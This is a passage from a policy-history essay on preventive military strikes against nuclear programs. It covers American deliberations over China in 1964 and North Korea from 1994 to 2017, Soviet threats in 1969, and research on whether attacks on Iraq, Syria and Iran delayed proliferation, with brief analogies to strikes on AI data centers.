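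Analysts took the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, apparently because it resembled a French one. They thought the building at Lanzhou could hold about 1,800 of the 4,000 enrichment stages needed for weapons-grade uranium. A document held by the National Security Archive, apparently one of Robert Johnson's studies, estimated that production there would start in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969. Taiwan's intelligence service reported that Lanzhou was already active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have believed it.

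In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur, in western China. The CIA judged that the site could be ready within two months but that China would not have enough plutonium for a test. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, found this absurd, since nobody would put up the tower without a bomb to test. He also had agents' reports that China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had told the leader of Mali to expect a test in October. On October 15 the CIA's scientists conceded that a test could come "at any time" but still spoke of the next six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. American aircraft collected debris that turned out to contain uranium-235, and officials could not say where China had got it.

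These mistakes would have undermined an attack. The simplest covert plan, a single raid on Baotou, would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou running, although it might later have cut off some of the plant's supplies. By September 1964, air strikes on both known sites, Baotou and Lanzhou, would probably have come too late to stop the first test. Chinese workers had already assembled a complete device, including its uranium core, on August 19, at a complex near Jiuquan that was not on Robert Johnson's list of known targets. The strikes would still have limited how many bombs China could build afterward. The bombing of Iran in 2025 had the same problem, because the uranium Iran had already enriched probably survived.

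### The decision of September 1964

The CIA director and the secretaries of state and defense met Bundy at the State Department on September 15. They agreed that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action" and that the United States might attack the plants if it found itself at war with China. They also agreed to approach Moscow again, about a warning to China or even joint military action. President Johnson approved all of this the same day.

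The advisers objected to attacking alone and without provocation, but they had not rejected an attack in principle, so the Soviet answer still mattered. When Bundy raised the subject on September 25, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had "no importance" for either superpower. Burr and Richelson think this effectively settled the matter.

The title of The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) probably gives Robert Johnson too much credit. Rusk liked his work, and a White House aide thought it had removed much of the reason for attacking. But President Johnson is known to have received only a short summary, and Bundy stayed interested in using force. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on one memo about a strike, though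 Burr and Richelson say he may only have wanted more analysis.

The president had other reasons not to attack. He was running as the candidate of peace against the hawkish Barry Goldwater, and he was trying to keep China out of the war in Vietnam. He might well have refused to attack even without the study. The study gave his officials a respectable case for waiting and a policy to go with it. On September 29, the State Department announced that China might soon test a bomb, so that the news would cause less shock. The test caused no panic in East Asia outside Taiwan.

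### Preventive war against the Soviet Union

Americans had already debated a similar question about the Soviet Union, on a much larger scale. Until August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and for several years afterward it had far more than the Soviet Union. Some officers and politicians wanted to use this advantage before it disappeared. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, gave a speech suggesting that the United States start a war to compel peace, and President Harry Truman's administration disowned it. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear sites within a week if ordered to.

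Even President Dwight Eisenhower raised the possibility of preventive war. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state that an endless arms race might force the country to ask whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had rejected preventive war in its official security policy.

NSC-68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, contains the main practical objection to attacking the Soviet Union. They judged that a nuclear attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Robert Johnson's case against attacking China was similar, but an attack on the Soviet Union would have meant a world war from the first day, while a raid on two Chinese plants might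 have stayed small. That makes American restraint toward the Soviet Union easier to explain, even though the Soviet threat was much greater.

Intelligence was poor here too. Shortly before the first Soviet test, the CIA's best guess for its date had been the middle of 1953.

### Moscow's turn to ask

Six years after Harriman's trip, it was the Soviet Union that raised the idea of an attack. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River, and the two sides fought again in August, far to the west. That month a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear plants.

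Burr and Richelson consider it uncertain whether Moscow meant to attack. The question may have been a real attempt to learn how Washington would react, or a threat that Moscow expected the Americans to pass on to Beijing. Richard Nixon, by then president, had started to see China as a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union. According to Patrick Tyler, Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike, but in public his administration said that it would be deeply concerned by a wider war. Moscow, which had turned down a joint attack in 1963, could not count on American approval for its own.

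China was also a more dangerous target than in 1964. It had tested a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and it might have been able to hit Soviet cities in the Far East. Even without these weapons, a war could have tied down the Soviet army along thousands of kilometers of border. The Soviet premier met Zhou at Beijing airport in September 1969, and border talks opened in October. The Soviet threat may have helped persuade China to negotiate, but it did not stop the nuclear program. China carried out two more tests that September.

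### Was the United States right to wait?

Burr and Richelson expect little dispute that restraint was wise and that an attack would have done far more harm than good. The record mostly supports them. China promised on the day of its first test never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has not used them since. Nixon believed that China's nuclear potential made a new approach to the country necessary, and he visited Beijing in 1972. That visit is hard to imagine so soon after an American attack on China.

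But China was not always cautious. Its ambush of Soviet troops in 1969 was reckless, and having a bomb may have made Mao Zedong, China's leader, more willing to risk it. Rathjens was also right to worry about other countries. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly with China in mind, and China later helped Pakistan design a bomb. An attack in 1964 might have delayed all this. But Robert Johnson estimated that the delay would have been four or five years, and China would then have resumed building a bomb with a stronger grievance.

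The claim that restraint was vindicated also depends on a comparison with an attack that never happened. China might have absorbed a raid quietly, as Syria did in 2007, or it might have attacked Taiwan. The good outcome does not prove that the risk was small, since a cautious policy can succeed through luck. Robert Johnson's reasoning is better evidence than the outcome, because he predicted China's general behavior and gave reasons for his prediction.

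His main reason was that the United States would remain so much stronger that it could deter a nuclear China. That held for decades. China deployed its first missiles able to reach the continental United States only in the early 1980s. It now has several hundred warheads, but it has also become the industrial power he described, with more to lose. A government deciding whether to strike Chinese data centers could not use this argument if it believed what *Superintelligence Strategy* claims, that the first state to control a superintelligence might dominate all the others. That government might then have no superior force with which to deter China, so waiting would look much more dangerous than it did in 1964.

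## Why was North Korea never struck?

In June 1994 the United States had a plan to bomb Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. It held back mainly because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response, and it instead negotiated a freeze that lasted eight years. The freeze collapsed in the winter of 2002–03, while the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. By 2017, when Americans were debating a limited strike, North Korea had nuclear weapons and an unknown number of hidden sites. Critics of the 1994 decision say it passed up the least dangerous chance to strike, but a strike then would probably not have ended the program and might have started the worst war since the 1950s.

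### A threat that needed no bomb

Seoul is only about 50 kilometers from the border with North Korea. In Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*, Ashton Carter, who was an assistant secretary of defense in 1994, described a million North Korean troops near the border, thousands of artillery pieces trained on Seoul, and Scud missiles aimed at the rest of the country. This was deterrence by punishment. The guns did nothing to protect the reactor at Yongbyon, but they put an American ally's capital at risk, and the United States could not destroy them first without starting the war it wanted to avoid. (A government could protect an AI project in the same way, without fortifying a single data center.)

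American officials faced the risk of North Korean retaliation long before they worried about a North Korean bomb. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, President Nixon's staff collected more than 25 military options. *The United States and the North Korea Nuclear Threat* (Wampler 2019) describes one that would have used tactical nuclear weapons on up to twelve military targets. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, concluded that "the trick in any action taken would be to preclude a counter blow". He thought that a raid by 25 aircraft would do little more political damage than a raid by three, so next time Nixon would probably either do nothing or choose an option near the extreme end of the list.

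By 1991, American officials expected Yongbyon to produce a weapon by the mid-1990s. South Korea seriously considered its own raid that year, according to Fuhrmann. Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, told South Korean and Japanese leaders that even discussing military measures could endanger diplomacy.

### The plan for Yongbyon

The crisis began when the IAEA found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants and asked for special inspections. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the spring of 1994 it prepared to unload the fuel from its small reactor at Yongbyon, about 8,000 rods containing enough plutonium for five or six bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a plan to destroy the site with conventional weapons.

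Planners worked out where a precision weapon would have to land to destroy each building at Yongbyon. The targets included the reactor, the fuel plant, the reprocessing plant and further reactors under construction. The plan was to use cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). The reactor contained graphite, which can burn, so a fire might have carried radioactive material downwind as at Chernobyl. The planners were confident that they could prevent this and bury the plutonium under the rubble, but the plan was never tested.

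Ashton Carter said in his Senate testimony, *Three Crises with North Korea* (2003), that the strike would have set North Korea back "many years". But he also said that North Korea had extracted some plutonium in 1989, perhaps enough for one or two bombs, and that no outsider knew where it was. Even a perfect strike might therefore have left North Korea with the material for a first bomb and delayed only the rest of the arsenal.

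### What a war would have cost

*US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994* (Pennington, 2017) cites a Pentagon estimate, reported in Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, that 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops would be killed or wounded in the first three months of a war. The Los Angeles Times' review of the book, also titled *The Two Koreas*, mentions a million dead, including more than 100,000 American soldiers, and a cost above $100 billion. Ashton Carter spoke of "many, many tens of thousands of deaths" on all sides.

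These figures differ partly because they count different things, but they also seem to be based on different assumptions about the war. Ashton Carter expected to destroy North Korea's armed forces within a few weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a million dead. All three figures are for a full-scale war, so their relevance to the decision depends on how likely a strike was to start one. If the chance was one in five, the Pentagon's figures imply an expected 108,000 military casualties, excluding civilians.

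Ashton Carter would have accepted that risk. He wanted to warn North Korea before the strike that attacking the South would end its own regime, which would have made retaliation suicidal. But he conceded that nobody could promise the president that North Korea was bluffing. Perry expected North Korea to retaliate and decided against the strike. He later told Frontline that "we were willing to risk war", and he probably meant it, because the administration was still threatening sanctions and preparing to send more troops.

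*The Last Korean Meltdown*, in The Daily Beast, reports that Perry went over the strike plan with his commanders on June 14 and briefed President Bill Clinton two days later on ways to defend South Korea. Perry told PBS he believed reinforcements could greatly reduce American and South Korean casualties. But North Korea might have mistaken the reinforcements for the start of an invasion. According to the National Security Archive, Perry most feared a war that began through miscalculation. Carpenter, an analyst at the Cato Institute, notes that Clinton later cited a "sobering estimate" as one reason he did not approve air strikes.

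### Jimmy Carter and the freeze

Former president Jimmy Carter had held an invitation to North Korea since 1991, but Washington did not let him go until June 1994. Clinton said only that he "had no objection" to the trip, and gave Carter a list of American demands to pass on. On June 16, the day of Perry's briefing, Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang. Six days later Clinton suspended the threat of sanctions and agreed to resume talks. The Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* blames the visit for this reversal.

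The two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. According to Alvarez (2020), who was on the team sent to secure the spent fuel, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil, economic cooperation and two modern power reactors. It was eventually to dismantle its existing plants and let the spent fuel leave the country, but the two sides never reached that stage.

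The freeze held for eight years, with inspectors on site. Ashton Carter estimated that without it North Korea could have had about fifty bombs' worth of plutonium by 2003. He must have assumed that North Korea would finish the larger reactors it was building. The small one had produced about six bombs' worth in roughly five years, so eight more years would have added only about ten. Even by this lower estimate, the freeze achieved much of what the strike was meant to achieve, without North Korea shelling Seoul.

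The Agreed Framework did not recover the plutonium from 1989 or limit missiles, and inspectors had no regular way to look for a weapons laboratory or an enrichment plant elsewhere. A strike on Yongbyon would have left the same gaps. It might also have persuaded North Korea to put more effort into hidden sites, as the Osirak raid persuaded Saddam.

The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* argues that the threats were a mistake from the start. It says that North Korea clearly wanted a bargain, and that cutting off its trade would only have given it a good reason to want a bomb. Kim's quick response to Jimmy Carter supports the claim that North Korea wanted a bargain. But the country started a secret uranium program during the freeze, so it may also have wanted a bomb.

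### The winter of 2002–03

North Korea admitted to the uranium program in October 2002, according to American officials. Pollack's *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* describes how the two governments undid nearly a decade of diplomacy by December, while the prospect of war with Iraq preoccupied American policymakers. North Korea expelled the inspectors and moved to restart the reactor. By early February 2003, news reports indicated that trucks were carrying the spent fuel rods out of Yongbyon.

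Once North Korea had moved the fuel, an attack could no longer achieve most of what the 1994 plan intended. Bombs could still have wrecked the reactor and the reprocessing plant, but not the fuel. Carter and Perry warned in *The Crisis Last Time* that North Korea could extract about five bombs' worth of plutonium within weeks, and that the plutonium could then be anywhere.

The evidence of a planned attack is weaker for 2003 than for 1994. President George W. Bush said he wanted a diplomatic solution. Ashton Carter still thought preventing a nuclear North Korea was worth substantial risks, but even he told Frontline that force would not be realistic until diplomacy had failed, because South Korea would bear the brunt of any retaliation. Some people in Washington also objected to bargaining. Richard Perle, a member of a Pentagon advisory board, told Frontline that the United States should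 not pay the North Koreans to sit down and talk. So the United States was neither attacking nor negotiating when North Korea took the fuel rods out of storage.

The confrontation was also over the less urgent danger. By Ashton Carter's account, the uranium program was years from producing as much material as the rods already contained. By challenging it, the United States lost the freeze on the faster plutonium program. The administration could argue, with some justification, that a government caught cheating on one program could not be trusted on another, but the freeze had never depended on trust because inspectors were watching the rods.

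In June 2006, *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy* (Carter and Perry 2006) called for destroying a long-range missile on the ground before North Korea could test it. Perry had earlier rejected a strike on the whole plutonium program. Bush did not order an attack on the missile, which failed soon after launch. North Korea tested its first nuclear device that October.

### A worm that could not get in

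Around 2009 and 2010, while Stuxnet was sabotaging Iran's nuclear program, the United States reportedly tried a similar attack on North Korea's. The Star's *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015), a Reuters report, says that Stuxnet's developers built a related worm that would activate when it found Korean-language settings on a computer. The National Security Agency led the effort but could not get the worm onto the machines that ran the weapons program, because North Korea was too secretive and its networks were too isolated. North Koreans needed police permission to own a computer, whereas Iran had contacts with companies around the world.

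The report relies on unnamed officials, and Lawfare's *Failed North Korean Cyber Attack* calls it "lightly sourced". Some technical evidence supports it. Costin Raiu of Kaspersky said that software related to Stuxnet had infected a computer in North Korea in March or April 2010. This suggests that someone was attempting an attack, but it doesn't show how far they got.

Experts told Reuters that North Korea's centrifuges and control systems were similar enough to Iran's for Stuxnet to work on both. But they doubted that a successful attack would have mattered much, because North Korea probably had another enrichment site and already had plutonium, which is made without centrifuges. By then it had also tested two nuclear devices.

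Claims about sabotaged missile tests are harder to judge because, as with Iran's fragile centrifuges, an outsider can't easily tell sabotage from bad engineering. In March 2017 The New York Times reported that President Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile program three years earlier, and that an unusual number of launches had since failed. Skeptics answered that new missiles often fail without sabotage. Any effect was temporary, since in late November 2017 North Korea successfully tested a missile with an estimated range of 13,000 kilometers, enough to reach anywhere in the continental United States.

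### The "bloody nose"

President Donald Trump had vowed to stop North Korea from reaching that point. During 2017 and early 2018, Washington debated a "bloody nose" strike, an attack on one or a few targets meant to frighten Kim Jong Un without starting a general war. It is unclear how close the administration came to ordering one.

The idea of a small strike had the weakness that Kissinger had identified in 1969. It would leave North Korea's artillery and missiles intact, so its success depended on Kim recognizing within minutes that the strike was small and choosing not to use them. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Korea, pointed out that people who wanted the strike believed threats could not restrain Kim once he had a missile that could reach America, yet expected threats to restrain him after an attack.

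Perry still opposed a strike in 2017, though he wanted to keep the option. He did not expect North Korea to start a nuclear war, because its leaders cared above all about survival. But he worried that if they were losing a conventional war and the regime was about to fall, they would have little reason to hold back their nuclear weapons. Instead of ordering a strike, Trump met Kim in June 2018, and their talks collapsed the following year.

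### What is left to bomb

| | June 1994 | Early 2003 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium beyond the reach of a strike | Perhaps one or two bombs' worth | The same, plus rods holding about six more | Unknown, much of it probably in warheads |
| Uranium enrichment | None known | A program years from large output | At least three locations |
| Warheads | None known | Perhaps one or two | About 60 |
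| Main threat of retaliation | Artillery and Scuds | Artillery and Scuds | The same, plus nuclear missiles |

The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) lists enrichment plants at Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, and says the IAEA has identified another at Yongbyon. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that four enrichment plants were running every day, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). Between mid-September and late October 2026, North Korea built the shell of another extension at Yongbyon. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and open sources, so there may be unlisted plants.

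*World nuclear forces*, from the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea had about 60 warheads in January 2026 and enough fissile material for at least 90. The warhead estimate has risen by 30 since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). SIPRI finds no public evidence of a working warhead for the missiles that can reach the United States, but North Korea has more than a hundred launchers for a medium-range missile that can reach South Korea and much of Japan. The arsenal therefore still deters Washington largely by threatening US allies, as North Korean artillery did in 1994.

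### Did Washington wait too long?

An attack would certainly have been less dangerous in 1994 than at any time since, because North Korea had one known complex, no known enrichment plant and at most a bomb or two. Even then, the Pentagon estimated that an attack could lead to more than half a million military casualties in three months, and it was uncertain how long it would delay the nuclear program.

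The benefit of a strike also depends on how much harm the North Korean bomb has done. In 2003 Ashton Carter gave five reasons why a North Korean bomb would be intolerable, and the record since then is mixed. North Korea helped Syria build its reactor, but no one has shown that it sold a bomb or plutonium. The regime has not collapsed and lost control of its weapons. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have not built their own. Carter also feared that the bomb would damage the wider effort against proliferation, which is hard to measure, and that it would make North Korea bolder. North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island in 2010 gives this last fear some support. The harm so far is much less than the war Perry feared in 1994 would have done, but the danger remains, and a war in Korea today could be nuclear.

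Restraint in 1994 looks right, particularly because a freeze was available. The decisions of 2002 and 2003 are harder to defend. The United States could have tried to keep the freeze at Yongbyon while arguing about uranium enrichment. North Korea might have refused, but asking would not have put Seoul at risk, and in autumn 2002 the fuel rods were still in storage and monitored by inspectors.

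## Across all the cases, do attacks delay proliferation?

Attacks have probably delayed nuclear programs a little on average, but there are so few cases that the average is a poor guide to the next attack. The main study finds a modest delay from peacetime attacks and a smaller one from wartime attacks. Before June 2025 there had been only two peacetime attacks, and one of them, the raid on Osirak, may well have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The delay lasted where a government had no other route to a bomb or would not pay for one, and usually a later war then ended the program.

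### Sixteen attacks on four programs

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It includes only cases where a government used force against facilities linked to a weapons program in order to delay a bomb, which excludes killing scientists. Kreps and Fuhrmann infer the delay from the history of each raid, looking at whether the attackers hit the right building, what other facilities the state had, and whether foreign suppliers would help it rebuild.

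They conclude that the effectiveness of strikes falls between what skeptics and advocates claim. The peacetime raids delayed the target's program, but the effect was "rather modest". Wartime raids achieved less because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, many of the bombs dropped on Iraqi nuclear plants missed, and according to Fuhrmann most were unguided.

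The sixteen attacks that Fuhrmann lists for this period fell on the programs of only four countries (Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria), and several hit the same plant, so the effective sample is smaller than sixteen. Iraq's raids on Bushehr were also part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry, so it is doubtful that they were meant to delay a bomb.

The finding about peacetime attacks depends on two raids, Osirak and al-Kibar. *Attacking the Atom* came out in April 2011, a few months before Braut-Hegghammer published her interviews with Iraqi scientists, which suggest that the Osirak raid set off a secret weapons program. If she is right, the only clear peacetime success is al-Kibar, and Syria fell into civil war three and a half years after that raid.

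Kreps and Fuhrmann also note that the attacks that delayed a program came well before any bomb was imminent, when an attack is hardest to defend under international law. They expect early attackers to face more condemnation. In a memoir passage that Fuhrmann quotes, George W. Bush wrote that the Air Force could have destroyed al-Kibar, "no sweat", but that bombing it without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". When Israel bombed al-Kibar, few leaders condemned it.

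### Which programs do states attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps had already studied what leads states to attack. Their 2010 paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. In their statistical tests, states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation made no clear difference.

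The finding about past conflict is statistically strong. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, records that another team reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result, an estimated effect of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, chance would produce an estimate that far from zero only about once in 200 tries. Rerunning the code checks the calculations but not whether the list of cases is complete, and the list omits plans that governments never disclosed.

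The finding about retaliation is harder to reconcile with the case histories, since North Korea's artillery was a main reason the United States held back in 1994. The mismatch is probably because the study groups attacks that governments carried out with those they only considered. A president who fears retaliation may still ask for a plan and then decide not to use it. Fuhrmann's later survey supports this reading, attributing American restraint toward China and North Korea partly to the military consequences, and India's decision not to bomb Kahuta partly to fear of condemnation.

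In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps used these results to argue that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Both countries attacked Iran in 2025. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes the year before, so the attacks count less against the theory than they otherwise would.

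### Why comparing attacked and spared programs misleads

A simple comparison between the programs that states attacked and those they spared suggests that attacks work. None of the four attacked programs has produced a bomb so far. Fuhrmann names six countries whose facilities a rival considered attacking but left alone: Israel, China, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. All six built nuclear weapons, though South Africa later gave them up.

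A comparison of attacked states with those left alone can't show that attacks work, because the two groups differed in other ways. Germany had already given up on a wartime bomb. Iraq was getting closer to one until it lost the Gulf War. Syria collapsed, and Iran has apparently never decided to build a bomb. Attackers also choose targets they can reach at a tolerable risk, which ruled out China because it was too large and North Korea because it was too dangerous. States strong enough to discourage an attack are often strong enough to build a bomb, so leaving them out of the attacked group makes attacks look more effective than they are.

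The comparison can also make attacks look less effective than they are, because governments are most likely to attack programs run by hostile and determined rulers, who might have a better than average chance of getting a bomb whatever anyone does. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the one in the other direction.

The comparison also omits programs that nobody seriously threatened. Algeria, for example, may have wanted a bomb but did not build one. Fuhrmann thinks Israel left it alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Counting countries like Algeria would make restraint look better.

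More elaborate statistics only partly help. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) compares the main policies that governments used against weapons programs between 1945 and 2012. Countries often face sanctions, threats and offers at the same time, so Petrovics tries to separate their effects, counting backfires as well as successes. Lasting offers of cooperation worked best at persuading states to reduce their programs, while coercive policies carried the greatest risk of speeding them up. The proposed explanation is that an attack or threat convinces a government that it has a dangerous enemy, which gives it a stronger reason to want a bomb.

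That mechanism is believable, but the result may partly reflect who receives which policy, because governments offer lasting cooperation to friends and bomb enemies. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) says that in the 1970s Washington used its "security leverage" to talk South Korea out of buying a reprocessing plant and to get Taiwan to shut down a reactor. Unlike Saddam, both depended on the United States for protection. Petrovics controls for other known causes of proliferation, but no control fully captures how badly a ruler wants a bomb. The draft also claims that Syria, like Iraq, responded to an attack by "doubling down", but inspectors have found no sign of a second Syrian reactor.

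### How much faster would the target have to work?

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows what the argument over backfiring depends on. Suppose that a program has $W$ years of work left, an attack adds $D$ years of work, and the target then works $m$ times as fast as before. ($D$ stands here for the damage, not for the net delay.) Without the attack, the bomb arrives after $W$ years. With it, the bomb arrives after $(W+D)/m$ years, so the net delay is

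$$\frac{W+D}{m} - W.$$

The attack buys time only if this is above zero, which means that

$$m < 1 + \frac{D}{W}.$$

Suppose a target has eight years of work left and an attack adds three. The target must then work about 1.4 times as fast to finish when it would have without the attack. If it doubles its pace, it finishes the 11 years of work in five and a half years and has its bomb two and a half years sooner than if it had not been attacked. The table varies these numbers, all of which are invented.

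| Work left | Work the attack adds | Break-even pace | Bomb at 1.5 times the old pace | Bomb at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 3 years | 1.4 | 8 months sooner | 2.5 years sooner |
| 8 years | 8 years | 2 | 2 years 8 months later | No change |
| 2 years | 3 years | 2.5 | 16 months later | 6 months later |
| 2 years | 6 months | 1.25 | 4 months sooner | 9 months sooner |

If an early and a late attack add the same amount of work, the delay from the late one is harder to make up, because the target has less remaining work to speed up. But late attacks tend to add less work, because an advanced program usually has trained staff, spare sites and perhaps a stock of fissile material that survive the bombing. This is consistent with Kreps and Fuhrmann's finding that the successful attacks came early.

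The result also depends on what the target would have done anyway. If the government in the first row was already about to raise its pace by half, it would finish in five years and four months without an attack. If the attack leads it to double its pace instead, it finishes in five and a half years, which delays the bomb by two months. Doubling the pace can therefore make the attack a serious backfire or a tiny success, depending on earlier plans that outsiders may never see. This is why so much of the argument over Osirak is about Saddam's intentions before 1981.

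Measuring $m$ is also hard. If the disputed early figures are right, Iraq's nuclear staff grew at least fourteenfold between 1981 and 1991. The program would not have sped up by the same factor, because new people need training and one slow step can hold up everyone else.

The model is least useful when the government was not trying to build a bomb. According to American estimates, the June 2025 strikes raised the time Iran would need from about four and a half months to ten and a half. That makes the break-even pace about 2.3, which Iran could hardly beat, since the estimates presumably already assume an urgent effort. But if the strikes persuaded Iran to start a project it would otherwise never have started, they brought a bomb closer no matter how many centrifuges they destroyed.

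### What happened after each attack

The table compares the main campaigns. It leaves out Bushehr, since a bomb was probably not the main concern there.

| Campaign | Damage | Effort afterward | Other route to a bomb | Inspectors' access afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–44 | Heavy-water production stopped; part of the stock sunk | Little change | Graphite reactor, rejected on cost | None during the war |
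| Iraq, 1981 | Only large reactor destroyed | Grew, in secret | Uranium enrichment | Continued at declared sites; missed the secret program |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Many known sites hit, others missed | Main program ended, though Iraq hid equipment | Enrichment, until inspectors dismantled it | Very broad, under the ceasefire terms |
| Syria, 2007 | Only known reactor destroyed | No known new attempt | None found | One visit to the site in 2008; little more until 2024 |
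| Iran, sabotage and killings, 2007–21 | Centrifuges and workshops; several scientists | Grew, with better centrifuges and 60% enrichment | Enrichment at several sites | Reduced in 2021 |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Three known enrichment plants and senior weapon specialists; most of the uranium probably survived | No visible rebuilding; secret work unknown | Perhaps a small hidden cascade | None at the bombed sites |

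The extent of the damage predicts very little about whether an attack delays proliferation. The raids on Osirak and al-Kibar each destroyed the target's only large reactor, but Iraq and Syria reacted in opposite ways.

### When the delay lasted

Fuhrmann and Kreps attribute past successes to a few conditions. The target's facilities were concentrated in one place, the attacker knew where they were, and the raid sometimes "stigmatized" the program so that foreign suppliers stopped helping. These conditions make it easier to destroy a reactor, but they do not guarantee much delay. Osirak, for example, met all of them, including the loss of foreign help, since France declined to rebuild the reactor.

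France's refusal may have contributed to the backfire. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the Duelfer Report, the findings of the American team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion. The report concluded that the raid and Iraq's "subsequent failure to replace or rebuild" the reactor compelled Iraq to enrich uranium more secretly. A rebuilt Osirak might have kept Iraqi scientists working there, alongside many French technicians. Losing a supplier delays a bomb only if the state cannot make progress on its own.

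How long an attack delays a nuclear program depends less on the damage than on whether the target has another route to a bomb and is willing to fund it. Syria had no other known route, and Germany would not pay for one. Iraq had another route and, after 1981, a ruler willing to spend heavily on it.

In a 2011 Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer proposes a broader rule that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the program is. If a state has barely started, an attack may make a bomb seem too expensive. If it is partway to making its own fissile material, the results are mixed, because rebuilding costs more but the government also has a new reason to want a deterrent. If it has mastered the whole process, an attack may speed up the program, since the experts know how to rebuild and influential people have a stake in doing so. She compares this pattern to a bell curve, but the risk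 she describes keeps rising as the program matures. Syria fits the rule well, but Iraq fits it less well because it was still at an early stage when it was attacked in 1981 and yet became more determined.

She also asks, "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" In Germany, Iraq and Syria, military defeat or civil war finally ended the prospect of a bomb. An attack was most useful if it delayed a program until such an event, which is roughly how defenders of the Osirak raid see it. But Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later, so if the raid helped in this way, it was mostly by luck.

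Force was also more effective in Iraq when it supported inspections. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, which the Gulf War had left mostly intact. According to Fuhrmann, the strike was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and it significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment work. The bombing of December 1998, supposedly aimed at Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, seems to have hit only one site relevant to the nuclear program. By then inspectors had spent seven years dismantling what the 1991 bombing had missed.

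### What the war with Iran has added

The campaigns of June 2025 and February 2026 roughly doubled the number of peacetime attacks, but both were against Iran, so researchers can learn little from them about how other states would react. Researchers can still use the campaigns to test what scholars had predicted for Iran.

Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack on Iran to achieve little because its facilities were scattered, some were probably secret, and it depended less on foreign help than Iraq or Syria had. The American estimate of about six months' delay fits that forecast fairly well. They seem to have been less accurate about the recovery. They thought Iran had the experts to rebuild "in relatively short order", but CSIS found no significant effort to restore the main bombed sites. The loss was large, since the two main enrichment sites had held close to 22,000 centrifuges, according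 to the Institute for Science and International Security's *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025). Fear of another raid may explain the lack of rebuilding better than a lack of ability.

Soon after the first Israeli strikes, the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* argued that they had moved Iran back from the threshold "only slightly and likely temporarily", partly because Israel could not reach Fordow on its own. American bombers soon removed that obstacle. The association was more worried that the attack had made an Iranian bomb more likely in the long run, and that question remains open. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, is more favorable to the strikes. He argues that leaving Iran alone was also dangerous, because it had been accumulating highly enriched uranium and resuming weapons-related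 research. He accepts that the strikes could help Iranians who want a bomb, but thinks they could also help those who would rather keep the option open without building one.

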